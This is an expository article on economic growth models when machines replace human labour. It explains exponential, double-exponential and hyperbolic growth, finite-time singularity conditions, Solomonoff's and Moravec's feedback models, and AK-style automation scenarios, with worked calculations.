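# Faster exponential growth and superexponential growth when machines replace human labour

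## Growth rates, doubling times and two ways for growth to speed up

Economic growth is the increase over time in the goods and services that an economy produces. Economists who study artificial intelligence (AI) have built models of what would happen to growth if machines could do the work that people do now, including the research that leads to better machines. Growth speeds up in most of these models. In some, the growth rate rises to a higher level and stays there, while in others it keeps rising indefinitely.

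In their literature review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2020) compare faster exponential growth with superexponential growth. Their example of the first is the Industrial Revolution, which raised the growth rate of the world economy from near zero to over 2% a year. They call the second a "growth explosion", and they distinguish explosions in which output stays finite at every date from those in which it becomes infinite at a finite date. They add that physics rules out both infinite output and eternal exponential growth. A real economy could follow any of these paths only for a while, until it ran short of land, energy or something else. If a growth equation predicts infinite output at some date, it must therefore stop applying by then.

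### Growth rates and doubling times

The growth rate of a quantity y, written g, is its proportional change per unit of time: g = y'/y, where y' is the amount that y is gaining per year. An economy that produces 100 and adds 3 a year has the same growth rate, 3%, as one that produces 1,000 and adds 30. If g stays constant, y follows the equation

y' = gy

and its solution is y(t) = y(0) × e^(gt). This is exponential growth. Its doubling time is 0.693/g (0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2) and does not depend on size: an economy on such a path takes as long to go from 1 to 2 as from 500 to 1,000.

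These formulas assume that growth compounds continuously, so each addition starts to grow immediately. Official statistics compare each year's total with the previous year's, which gives a higher figure for the same path. A continuous rate of 4.3% adds 4.4% over a year, and a continuous rate of 45% adds 57%. The difference hardly matters for present-day economies. According to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), the International Monetary Fund expects the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026. At that pace, world output would double in just under 23 years.

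A faster exponential obeys the same equation with a larger g. Growth whose rate keeps rising needs a different equation, and the simplest candidate is

y' = a·y^(1+φ)

where a is a positive constant and φ (phi) sets how strongly the level already reached feeds back into growth. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, g = a·y^φ. If φ is zero, the level drops out and growth is exponential. If φ is above zero, the growth rate rises with y: at φ = 1, an economy that has doubled in size is growing at twice its former percentage rate, and at φ = 0.5 at about 1.4 times that rate. If φ is below zero, the economy still grows, but at a percentage rate that falls as it gets larger.

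Much of the literature uses this equation with slightly different notation. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, writes the whole exponent as a single symbol, which puts the dividing line at 1 instead of 0. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, draw the same line using an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Growth accelerates if a 1% higher level of technology raises the yearly gain in technology by more than 1%, and slows toward zero if it raises the gain by less. Exponential growth requires exactly 1%, which is why they call it a "knife-edge". They also warn that the elasticity can change, so a current acceleration may not last.

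*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) calls growth superexponential if it eventually overtakes every exponential, however fast. This requires the growth rate to rise past every fixed level and the doubling time to shrink towards zero. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) uses the word more loosely, for any growth whose rate increases over time. Growth whose rate keeps rising from 4.3% towards 45% without ever reaching it is superexponential by Davidson's definition but not by Ord's, because an ordinary exponential growing at 46% would eventually overtake it. The rest of the discussion follows Ord's stricter definition and treats this case as a slow transition to a faster exponential.

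### Four curves from one starting point

Suppose y equals 1 today. The table shows y along four paths. The rates of 4.3% and 45% come from a 2001 model in Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, in which the world economy grows at the lower rate without machines that can replace workers and at the higher rate with them.

| Path | Growth rate | y after 10 years | y after 20 years | y after 23 years | Years until y = 1,000 |
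|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 4.3% throughout | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 161 |
| Faster exponential | 45% throughout | 90 | 8,100 | 31,300 | 15 |
| Double exponential | starts at 4.3% and itself grows by 4.3% a year | 1.7 | 3.9 | 5.4 | 48 |
| Hyperbolic, y' = 0.043y² | 4.3% times y | 1.8 | 7.1 | 91 | 23 |

For the two exponentials, the time to a thousandfold rise is the natural logarithm of 1,000, or 6.91, divided by the growth rate. On the third path, the growth rate after t years is 0.043 × e^(0.043t). Adding this up over time gives the natural logarithm of y as e^(0.043t) − 1, which reaches 6.91 after 48 years. The first doubling takes 12.2 years, the second 8.0, the third 5.9 and the tenth about two.

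The fourth path follows the equation y' = a·y^(1+φ) with a = 0.043 and φ = 1. The reciprocal 1/y starts at 1 and falls by exactly 0.043 every year, so y = 1/(1 − 0.043t). After 1/0.043 = 23.3 years, the reciprocal reaches zero and y is infinite. The first doubling takes 11.6 years, the second 5.8, the third 2.9, and each later one half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 23.3 years. Some superexponential curves, such as the double exponential, stay finite forever.

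Both accelerating curves must eventually overtake the 45% exponential, but this takes decades. The hyperbolic curve does not reach a growth rate of 45% until year 21, 2.2 years before it becomes infinite. By then y is 10.5 on the hyperbolic path and about 12,900 on the exponential one. The hyperbolic curve catches up about six hours before it becomes infinite, when both curves are near 35,000. The double exponential needs about 85 years to catch up with the 45% exponential.

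"Superexponential" therefore means that a curve's growth rate rises over time, which gives very little information about how fast the curve is growing now. Over the first twenty years of the table, the faster exponential would be by far the most disruptive of the four curves to live through.

The same holds if the faster exponential is phased in gradually. If the growth rate climbs steadily from 4.3% to 45% over ten years and then stays there, y reaches 1,000 in just under 20 years, three years sooner than on the hyperbolic path. The hyperbolic path overtakes this one less than two days before its final date.

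### How the curves look on a logarithmic plot

On ordinary axes, all four curves eventually rise steeply and are impossible to tell apart by eye. A logarithmic plot shows the differences. Each equal step up its vertical axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor, so the slope of a line is the growth rate. The two exponentials become straight lines, one about ten times as steep as the other. The double exponential and the hyperbola bend upwards, and the hyperbola turns vertical as it nears 23.3 years.

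Davidson reads two historical records this way. Output per person in the United States since 1870 lies close to a straight line, with a slope of about 2% a year. Gross world product, the total output of all countries, gives a line that steepens over the past 2,000 years. On Davidson's figures, its growth rate took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, then a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. The US record looks exponential and the world record looks superexponential, although the US record covers only the most recent part of the same period.

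An upward bend on a logarithmic plot does not necessarily mean that growth is superexponential. Foresight Institute's *Singularity or Bust* points out that a shift from one exponential to a steeper one also appears as a short upward curve between two straight lines. Ord thinks progress could plausibly follow this path if AI systems take over AI research. Progress would first run at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain. The rate would then climb as machines took over more of the work and shortened each round of improvement, until the rounds could get no shorter. Progress would then follow a much faster exponential and finally plateau.

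An observer in the middle of that climb would see the growth rate rising year after year, just as on a curve whose growth rate never stops rising. The two curves differ at levels nobody has reached yet. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited range can be evidence for or against an explosion but cannot settle the question unless the form of the equation is already known. The answer therefore depends a good deal on theory, meaning an explanation of why the growth rate should depend on the level at all.

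### What goes into a growth model

So far the economy has been a single number whose growth depends on its own size. Growth models calculate that number from inputs. A production function is a formula that gives the output for any combination of inputs. The simplest version is Y = F(K, L), where Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. Capital covers machines, buildings and equipment, and labour is the work that people do. Most models add a technology level, A, which sets how much output a given amount of capital and labour yields.

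Economists usually assume that doubling every input doubles output. Trammell and Korinek justify this by imagining a second earth, with all its workers and machines, which would presumably produce as much as the first. But a bakery with one baker may gain a lot from a second oven and almost nothing from a tenth. Economists call this pattern diminishing returns, where each addition of one input raises output by less than the last if the other inputs stay fixed.

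How quickly the returns diminish depends on how well one input can substitute for another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. This is roughly the percentage by which buyers increase their use of one input relative to another when its relative price falls by 1%. It is zero for left and right shoes, which people buy in pairs whatever the price of each, and infinite for perfect substitutes, where buyers choose whichever is cheaper. Inputs are called gross complements if their elasticity is below one, in which case the scarce input limits output. If it is above one, they are gross substitutes, and plenty of one makes up for a lack of the other.

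Trammell and Korinek observe that people spent a larger share of their income on food when it was scarce, because other goods could not replace it. But factory goods took a larger share of spending as they became more plentiful, because they easily replace handmade goods.

The standard constant-elasticity formula for output, Y = (K^ρ + L^ρ)^(1/ρ), shows how much depends on the elasticity. Here ρ (rho) equals (elasticity − 1)/elasticity. Suppose labour, L, stays at one unit while capital, K, rises from one unit to a thousand.

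- At an elasticity of 0.5, output almost doubles, and no further amount of capital can take it past double.
- At an elasticity of exactly one, the formula takes another form, K^a × L^(1−a), which economists call Cobb-Douglas. With a = 1/3, roughly the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, output rises tenfold. More capital always helps, but capital alone cannot hold the growth rate above zero.
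- At an elasticity of 2, output rises about 266-fold.
- If capital and labour are perfect substitutes, it rises about 500-fold.

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a later paper with the same title as their first review, put the present elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at no more than one. Accumulating machines cannot by itself keep such an economy growing, and they attribute the long-run growth of rich countries, about 2% a year, to technology that makes each worker more productive. Computing shows the same limit. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* notes that a desktop computer now holds 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its users are not 100 million times more productive. The essay calls the tasks that hold output back "weak links".

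Labour limits growth today partly because spending money does not readily produce more of it. An input is accumulable if an economy can expand it by spending output on it, as it can with machines but not with land. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* describes labour as probably the only key input that cannot readily grow in line with the economy.

Davidson argues that for most of the past 10,000 years labour could accumulate as output grew. Extra output fed extra people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. On this account, the growth rate rose while the loop lasted. In the late nineteenth century, families in richer countries began to have fewer children as incomes rose. This ended the loop, and growth there settled at a roughly constant rate. Machines that could do all the work of people would let labour accumulate again, because an economy could spend its output on building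 more of them.

The growth rate would not necessarily start to climb again, because diminishing returns in production or in the search for new ideas may still hold growth back. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), growth becomes explosive only if the feedback from technology and from higher output is strong enough to overcome these diminishing returns.

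Some models rule out superexponential growth by assumption. Hanson assumes diminishing returns to all inputs taken together, explicitly to avoid superexponential growth. Sandberg observes that published growth models often use equations for the growth of knowledge that exclude explosive results, because the modellers consider such results unrealistic. Steady growth in such a model is therefore weak evidence that actual growth would be steady.

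Replacing people with machines might raise g in y' = gy, which would increase the growth rate once, or it might make φ positive in y' = a·y^(1+φ), so that the growth rate rises as the economy grows.

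## Which accelerating curves reach infinity in finite time

If φ is above zero in y' = a·y^(1+φ), y becomes infinite at a date that depends only on φ and on the current growth rate. The derivation follows the quantity 1/y^φ, which shrinks as y grows. Calculus gives its rate of change as −φ·y'/y^(1+φ). Putting a·y^(1+φ) in place of y' leaves −φ·a, which is a constant, so 1/y^φ falls in a straight line from its starting value:

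1/y^φ = 1/y0^φ − φ·a·t

Here y0 is the level at the start. Solving for y gives

y(t) = (1/y0^φ − φ·a·t)^(−1/φ)

The bracket reaches zero, and y reaches infinity, at

t* = 1/(φ·a·y0^φ)

The term a·y0^φ is the growth rate at the start. Any later moment could serve as the start, so the time left until the curve reaches infinity always equals 1/(φ × current growth rate).

An economy growing at 4.3% a year would reach infinity in 23.3 years if φ were 1, as on the hyperbolic path in the earlier table. It would take 47 years at φ = 0.5, 233 years at φ = 0.1 and about 2,300 years at φ = 0.01. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec worked through such cases with algebra software in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003). He found that the date moves further away as the exponent approaches 1 but disappears only when the exponent is exactly 1.

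Each doubling takes 1/2^φ times as long as the one before, which is half as long at φ = 1 and 93% as long at φ = 0.1. Durations that shrink by a fixed proportion add up to a finite total, however small the proportion, so the curve reaches infinity in finite time.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, apply the formula to AI software as an illustration, not a forecast. They take φ = 0.39 and a starting growth rate of 15.4% a month, which would double capability every 4.5 months if it stayed constant. Capability then reaches infinity after 1/(0.39 × 0.154) = 16.65 months. Because growth is accelerating, the first doubling takes only 3.9 months. If 4.5 months is instead the measured length of the first doubling, capability reaches infinity after 19 months. The two results differ by more than two months because "doubling time" can have either meaning once growth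 is no longer exponential.

Aghion, Jones and Jones solve the same equation in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They call a growth explosion Type I if it stays finite at every date, like the double exponential, and Type II if it reaches infinity at a finite date, like the hyperbola. In one of their examples, machines do all the work of producing goods while technology improves at a steady pace, which leads to a Type I explosion. If machines also take over all research, the explosion is Type II.

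Aghion and colleagues note that people who predict a date for a technological "singularity" may mean either type. They read the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge as predicting Type II, while the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects a singularity around 2045, seems to them to mean Type I.

### Between the exponential and the hyperbola

The equation y' = a·y^(1+φ) cannot produce Type I growth, because any φ above zero makes y reach infinity in finite time. Ord argues that this limitation comes from the choice of equation. Economists use powers because they are convenient, but other formulas produce growth that is faster than exponential and still finite at every date.

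Ord's test works for any formula. Let A stand for the capability of an AI system and f(A) for the amount it gains per year at level A. Climbing a small step dA then takes dA/f(A) years. Adding up the steps from the starting level A0 gives the time needed to climb all the way:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A0 to infinity

If this integral has a finite value, A becomes infinite at that date, and if the integral grows without limit, A stays finite at every date. The test requires f(A) to be positive at every level above A0, because otherwise A stops growing partway. Four formulas show where the boundary between the two cases lies (log is the natural logarithm throughout).

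- For f(A) = A, the time needed to reach level A is log A − log A0. This has no upper limit, so growth is exponential and A is never infinite.
- For f(A) = A·log A, the time is log(log A) − log(log A0). This also has no upper limit, although log(log A) is only 5.4 when A is 1 followed by a hundred zeros. A grows as a double exponential.
- For f(A) = A·(log A)², the time is 1/log A0 − 1/log A. It can never exceed 1/log A0, so A is infinite by then.
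- For f(A) = A², the time is 1/A0 − 1/A, and A is infinite at 1/A0. This is the hyperbola.

Ord works out many more cases. The table gives eight of them, leaving out constants that do not affect the shape.

| Yearly gain f(A) | Path of A over time | Infinite at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|
| √A | t² | No |
| A | e^t | No |
| A·log A | e^(e^t), a double exponential | No |
| A·log A·log(log A) | a triple exponential | No |
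| A·(log A)² | e^(1/(t* − t)) | Yes |
| A^1.001 | 1/(t* − t)^1000 | Yes |
| A² | 1/(t* − t) | Yes |
| e^A | −log(t* − t) | Yes |

Moravec had located the same boundary in 2003. He used 1 + log x in place of log x, which keeps growth from stalling at x = 1, where the logarithm is zero. Setting dx/dt = x·(1 + log x) gives a double exponential, but squaring the bracket makes x reach infinity in finite time. Multiplying the original formula by the logarithm of the logarithm gives a triple exponential, and each further nested logarithm adds another exponential layer without making x reach infinity in finite time. Raising the last factor to any power above 1 does make it do so. The threshold is therefore the endless product x·log x·log(log x)…, which grows only slightly faster than x itself.

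Suppose growth starts at 4.3% a year from x = 1. Under x·(1 + log x), the double exponential path in the earlier table, x reaches 1,000 after 48 years. Under x·(1 + log x)², it reaches 1,000 after 20 years and becomes infinite after 23.3. Under the hyperbola x², it also becomes infinite after 23.3 years but takes 23.2 to reach 1,000. Ord describes A·(log A)² as faster than any hyperbola yet less explosive, because less of the growth is packed into the final moment. By contrast, e^A lags behind every hyperbola until just before the end.

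A rising percentage growth rate is therefore poor evidence that a curve will reach infinity in finite time. Suppose a measure of AI capability, A, grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, then 30%, and so on. The growth rate after t months is 0.1t. Integrating this gives log A = 0.05t², so A = e^(0.05t²). A rises about 1,300-fold in one year and about three trillion-fold in two, when it is growing at 240% a month, but it remains finite at every date.

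On a hyperbolic path, the growth rate must rise faster and faster. Since g = a·y^φ, the growth rate increases by φ·g² per unit of time, so when g has tripled, its monthly increase must be nine times as large. In the 10-20-30 sequence, the monthly increase is constant.

Kurzweil thought the most plausible case was progress faster than exponential but slower than hyperbolic. In a 2003 exchange with Moravec and Vinge, which Sandberg quotes, he argued that a network such as the internet becomes more valuable to each user as it grows, but only in proportion to the logarithm of its size. The total value of a network with n users is then proportional to n·log n, and if knowledge grows in proportion to that value, it follows a double exponential. Kurzweil also found it hard to see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge.

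In Ord's version for AI research, A is the number of AI researchers. Each contributes in proportion to log A because researchers learn a little from one another, so total progress is proportional to A·log A.

The argument about networks depends on the logarithm, because the same reasoning leads to a hyperbola under Metcalfe's law, a better-known rule that values a network at n². The fact that the world is finite does not help to choose between the formulas, because it also rules out eternal exponential growth, and nobody rejects exponential equations for that reason.

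An earlier model of Kurzweil's derives a double exponential differently, by assuming that computing resources grow exponentially and that the growth rate of knowledge rises in step with them. Sandberg objects that more knowledge would presumably help to expand computing resources, and that any such feedback would make the model reach infinity in finite time. Ord concedes that the zone is narrow in equations of this kind. Growth leaves the zone if ideas become slightly harder to find or researchers duplicate a little of each other's work.

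### When each round of improvement takes time

All these equations assume that an improvement helps at once. In practice, somebody has to design a better chip, build it and install it before it can help design the next one, and a new AI model has to finish training before it can help. Ord compares this delay with the one in a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker 30 metres away. The howl rises in steps about a tenth of a second long, too short for most listeners to notice. The steps in AI development can last months or years. Ord calls the time for one trip round the feedback loop its generation time.

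The best-known argument for an infinity in computing depends on these rounds getting shorter. It goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who helped found the mathematical theory of machine learning. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, observed that the cost of computing power was halving about every four years, thanks to a community of at most several thousand creative scientists and engineers. Once a machine could do their work, people could copy it cheaply, because only the first one would need expensive training. When the machines had doubled the size of the research community, costs would halve every two years.

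Two equations describe the process. Let c be the size of the community, counting people and machines, starting at 1. Let x be the computing power a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and let R be yearly spending on machines.

c' = R·x

x'/x = 0.173·c

The first equation turns spending into additional researchers. The second makes the growth rate of computing power per dollar proportional to the number of researchers. Its constant, 0.173, is 0.693/4, the growth rate for a four-year doubling time. Together the equations give c' = 0.087·(c² − 1) + R. Once c is large, the c² term dominates and c follows a hyperbola.

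Solomonoff calculated that c becomes infinite after 4.6 years if R is 1, which means a year's spending would buy machines equal to the whole human community at starting prices. It takes 11.1 years at a tenth of that spending and 21.5 years at a hundredth. Cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because the falling price of computing soon makes up for the smaller budget.

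Ord retells the argument with simpler numbers. Suppose that human researchers need two years to double the speed of chips, and that digital researchers running on those chips then take over. When chip speed doubles, the researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes half a year, then a quarter, and so on. The total is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

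The tenth doubling takes about a day and a half, and the twentieth takes two minutes. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, so chip speed becomes infinite at the end of the fourth year.

If the digital researchers instead always work at ten times human speed, however good the chips become, each doubling takes 2/10 = 0.2 years. Replacing people then raises the growth rate tenfold, but only once, so growth remains exponential but is faster. After two years these researchers have made chips about 1,000 times faster, while the self-accelerating researchers have managed a single doubling. The self-accelerating researchers take the lead only two minutes before the end of the fourth year, when both groups have made chips roughly a million times faster.

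Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, draws the same distinction with money. Somebody who buys one bond and spends the interest has a slightly higher income from then on. Wealth grows exponentially only if the investor keeps reinvesting the interest in more bonds. In Yudkowsky's view, chip engineers who merely used computers were closer to the first case. Yudkowsky guessed that if Intel's engineers had received computers from ten years in the future, they might have doubled chip performance in 17 months instead of 18. A commenter objected that chip design depends on heavy simulation, which would make the feedback stronger than that.

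But if the engineers themselves ran as software on the chips, six doublings in hardware speed would make them work 64 times as fast. In that thought experiment, the first doubling takes 18 months, the second takes nine, and so on, so hardware speed reaches infinity after three years.

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, had reached the same equation by a different argument. Suppose each addition to the world's knowledge, W, multiplies computer speed, so that speed equals e^W. If a fixed number of people do the research, W grows steadily and speed grows exponentially, as it has in the history of computing. If computers do the research, W' = e^W, and knowledge and speed both become infinite in finite time. If people and computers both contribute, W' = 1 + e^W. Computer speed then grows almost exponentially for a long time, because the machines' share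 of the research starts out tiny, but knowledge and speed still become infinite in finite time.

The self-accelerating case requires every part of the work to speed up along with the machines, including the parts that happen in factories. Suppose that no doubling can take less than one month, perhaps because that is how long it takes to make a chip. The first five doublings then take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, so chips are 32 times faster after 46.5 months. The sixth would take three weeks without the limit, but now takes a month, as does every later one. The growth rate therefore stops rising at 24 times its initial value. These researchers take about six years to overtake those fixed at ten times human speed.

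Ord considers a floor of this kind very likely, and it ends the acceleration in Ord's account of AI taking over AI research. Some loops are long. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades, and developing a better method of training a large model takes months. Others, such as rewriting the software around a model, take seconds. Ord expects the short loops to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else about the system changes.

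Growth can keep accelerating even with a minimum generation time. In the chip example, the minimum brings growth back to a constant rate because each round multiplies speed by the same factor. If instead every round takes one year and adds A² to A, then A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, in the fifth year, more than three million. This growth is roughly double exponential, so its rate rises without limit, but A is still finite at any given date because only a finite number of rounds fit before it. In continuous time, the same rule, A' = A², gives a hyperbola that starts at 1 and reaches infinity after one year.

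Li and colleagues prove a matching result for a continuous model in which growth depends on the level of technology at an earlier time. With any fixed delay, however short, technology grows double exponentially instead of reaching infinity in finite time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also models feedback with a delay. In its model, small advances can amplify themselves without total capability growing indefinitely, and the delay becomes the limiting factor as research speeds up.

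In Ord's model of discrete rounds, A becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if it satisfies two conditions.

- The generation times add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who puzzled over fitting infinitely many steps into a finite stretch.
- The gains in A add up to an infinite total. Ord calls this the boundlessness condition.

The proof has three cases. If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many rounds fit before any date, and finitely many finite gains cannot make A infinite. If the gains have a finite total, A stays below a ceiling even after infinitely many rounds. If the generation times have a finite total but the gains do not, infinitely many rounds finish by a fixed date, and A exceeds every finite level by then.

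If either condition fails, the other cannot make up for it. Suppose that the nth round takes 1/n years. The total time 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit, so A never becomes infinite in finite time, even if every round multiplies it by 2^A. Now suppose that the nth round takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 years, and adds only 1/n to A. The total gain still has no limit, but the times add up to about 100.6 years, so A becomes infinite at that point. Even so, growth can be slow on any timescale that people would care about. If A starts at zero on this path, it has reached only about 415 after 99 years.

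Moravec's threshold also applies here. If the first generation of machines needs two years to design its successor, and the nth generation works n times as fast, the design times are 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2 and so on. Their total grows without limit, although the first thousand generations take only 15 years. If the nth generation works n² times as fast, the total is 3.3 years. For the total to be finite, speed must grow at least slightly faster than n·log n·log(log n)…, the same product as before.

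Ord concludes that superexponential growth without an infinity is the normal case once feedback takes time, and is rare only in equations that ignore the delay. The theorem supports this as long as generation times cannot shrink towards zero, which seems a safe assumption for anything involving physical equipment. It has much less bearing on how disruptive the growth would be before the floor on generation times takes effect. In the chip example, the first 46.5 months are identical with and without a floor.

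The theorem also shows that doubling time and generation time measure different things. In the example that adds A² every year, the average doubling time within a round shrinks towards zero while the generation time stays at one year. A shrinking doubling time shows that growth is accelerating, but only the generation time determines whether growth can reach infinity in finite time.

### What a model with an infinity is good for

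People who build these models do not expect the infinity to happen. Solomonoff wrote that infinities in scientific equations usually indicate that the equations are breaking down, and relied on a more modest prediction. With spending of ten million dollars a year, the research community would probably grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years before the calculated date. Even that assumed further breakthroughs on the scale of the transistor and the integrated circuit. (Ord allows that some narrow measures, such as the average time between a system's errors, could become infinite without anything impossible happening.)

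Li and colleagues recount that in 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population data and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The curve fitted that history reasonably well, but according to Sandberg, the data stopped following it around 1970. It failed because people began to have fewer children, which weakened the feedback behind the growth, and the earlier data did not show when this would happen.

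Sandberg judges a model that reaches infinity in finite time by how well it fits the past and present, where everything is finite. Physicists use theories of gravity in the same way, although those also contain infinities. Ord adds that an exponential, too, is usually the early part of an S-shaped curve that levels off. A hyperbola may fit for only a short time and still cover an enormous range of capability, because so much of the growth happens in that time.

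The calculated date of infinity can be a good guide to when large but finite changes happen. With the numbers that Li and colleagues use for AI software, a hundredfold improvement takes 13.9 months, a thousandfold improvement takes 15.5 and infinity takes 16.65. If the equation held only up to a thousandfold improvement, the date of infinity would overstate the time needed by about a month. The date is a worse guide when φ is smaller. At φ = 0.1, a thousandfold improvement comes only halfway to the calculated date, and the system may never reach the levels of capability that the equation gives for the second half.

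Li and colleagues replace smooth progress with separate advances that arrive at random, more often as capability rises. The condition for reaching infinity in finite time stays the same, but the single date becomes a range. If each advance doubles capability and the first takes 4.5 months on average, their formulas give an expected time to infinity of 19 months, with a standard deviation of seven months. The uncertainty shrinks only in proportion to the time left, so when the expected wait is down to one month, the standard deviation is still about 11 days.

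## Replacing workers with machines in production

If machines replace workers, an economy could follow any of several growth paths described so far. The path depends on whether the machines keep improving and whether production also needs an input in fixed supply, such as land.

Consider first an economy that still needs workers. People save a fraction s of output, Y, and spend it on new machines, while a fraction d of the existing machines, K, wears out each year. The stock of machines therefore changes by

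K' = sY − dK

Suppose that the saving rate, s, is 25%, the depreciation rate, d, is 5%, and output follows the Cobb-Douglas formula K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), with labour, L, fixed at one unit. An economy with one unit of machines produces one unit of output. It builds 0.25 units of machines a year and loses 0.05, so its machines grow at 20% a year and its output at a third of that rate, 6.7%. By the time it has five units of machines, output is only 1.7 and is growing at 1.2% a year. At 11.2 units, all saving goes to replacing worn-out machines, and output stops growing at 2.24. Doubling the saving rate raises this ceiling only to 3.2.

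Trammell and Korinek give a further reason to doubt that accumulating machines drove past growth. If machines and workers are gross complements, the share of income going to the owners of capital should shrink when the number of machines grows faster than the number of workers, but it has stayed at about a third.

Better technology can keep growth going. Suppose that the technology level, A, multiplies the whole formula and rises by 1%. Output rises by 1%, and so, after a while, does the stock of machines that people can afford to maintain. The extra machines add another third of 1% to output, which pays for more machines, which add a ninth of 1%, and so on. The total is 1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + … = 1.5%. If technology improves by 1% every year, output therefore grows by 1.5% a year in the long run. The general formula is

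g = g_A/(1 − a)

where g_A is the growth rate of technology and a is the exponent on capital, here 1/3, which also equals capital's share of income.

### Machines that can do all the work

Now suppose that machines can do anything workers can. Output is then the sum of what the two produce:

Y = AK + BL

Each worker produces B a year and each machine produces A. Since the economy can turn its output into machines, Trammell and Korinek interpret A as the number of machines that one machine can build per year. Putting this formula into K' = sY − dK and dividing by K gives the growth rate of the machine stock:

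K'/K = sA − d + sBL/K

The last term is the workers' contribution to building machines. It shrinks towards zero as machines multiply, so the growth rate settles at sA − d. With s = 25%, d = 5% and A = 1, this is 20% a year, which doubles output every 3.5 years. Out of every hundred machines, 75 produce consumer goods and 25 build new machines, while five wear out each year.

Economists call this the AK model. Output grows at the constant rate sA − d, because each new machine adds as much output as the first, however many there are. In the equation y' = a·y^(1+φ), φ is still zero. Replacing workers raises the growth rate once, so growth is still exponential but faster than before.

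Workers keep producing and earning as much as before, but their share of output falls quickly. If workers as a group and machines as a group each produce one unit at the start, the workers' share drops from half to 6% after ten years and to less than 1% after twenty.

The size of the jump in growth depends on A. In this example, output levels off if A is below 0.2, even though machines can do every job, because machines wear out faster than saving can replace them once workers' output has become unimportant. If the economy already grows at 2% a year, A must be above 0.28 for growth to speed up. If A is a third, growth is only 3.3% a year.

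In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate how cheap an AI worker would have to be for the economy to grow fast even if technology stayed fixed. In their model, the economy divides its investment between AI workers and other capital. Doubling both doubles output, so together they behave like K in the AK model. Using US figures, they find that growth exceeds 30% a year if an AI system that does one person's work costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7).

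Erdil and Besiroglu put the cost at about $15,000, based on 2023 hardware prices and the assumption that AI software needs as much computation as a human brain, which they take to be 10^15 operations per second. A is then 1.5, so a saving rate of 20% is enough for 30% growth. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, which is within the range of estimates they cite, the cost rises to $150,000. A then falls to about 0.3, and the economy would have to save its entire output to grow that fast. The calculation leaves out wear and tear and the cost of robot bodies, but they also expect hardware prices to keep falling. They call growth above 30% a year explosive, but the rate in this model is constant, so growth is still exponential.

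Two other estimates are based directly on physical production. According to the forum post *the industrial explosion*, robots and factories built with current physical technology could replicate themselves about once a year if AI did all the cognitive work. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses US government tables of what industries buy from each other, and concludes that the physical output of a fully automated economy would double roughly every year. If an economy can double that fast only by reinvesting everything, A is about 0.75, and an economy that reinvests a quarter of its output would grow at 14% a year. All these figures are rough, but all except the high estimate for the brain imply growth several times faster than today's.

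Erdil and Besiroglu also discuss an objection to using such models for a fixed human population. The objection is that twice as many workers and machines may well produce twice as much for twice as many people, but doubling what each person consumes could be harder without new inventions. They reply that rich people already consume far more than average people with the same technology, so raising everyone to that standard would multiply output many times over. This reply supports only a limited, though large, amount of growth, and they accept that fast growth is harder to achieve if AI does not also speed up research.

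#### How general the result is

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, derives a formula similar to AK + BL from any production function with constant returns, meaning that doubling every input doubles output. Suppose that AI systems can do every kind of work using a finite amount of computing power. A person who does a job then saves the computing power that the job would have used, so each worker counts as extra computing power. Doubling the total computing power, with workers counted this way, doubles output. The result still holds if people keep some work to themselves, provided that output can keep growing without more of that work.

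In Restrepo's model, output eventually grows at the same rate as computing power. Restrepo assumes that rate, whereas in the AK model the growth rate follows from saving and from how quickly machines can build machines. Steady growth in computing power therefore leads to steady growth in output, so Restrepo's result is not evidence on whether growth would keep accelerating.

The machines must also replace the workers who build machines. Trammell and Korinek describe a model by Mookherjee and Ray in which robots can do any work in producing final goods. If building robots always takes human labour, robots raise the limit on output but don't remove it. Growth continues indefinitely only if robots can help to build robots and, given plenty of capital, one robot's labour produces more than one new robot.

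Rapid growth is also possible without a collapse in the workers' share, but only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is exactly one. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy where machines can build more machines without people, but making consumer goods still takes workers. If the formula for consumer goods is Cobb-Douglas with an exponent of 1/3 on capital, machines that multiply at 20% a year raise consumption by 6.7% a year, and workers keep two thirds of the income from making consumer goods.

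### When the machines keep improving

So far A has been constant. If it instead improves at a steady rate, g_A, the result is the Type I explosion that Aghion and colleagues describe. With wear and tear included, output then grows at the rate

g = g_A + sA − d

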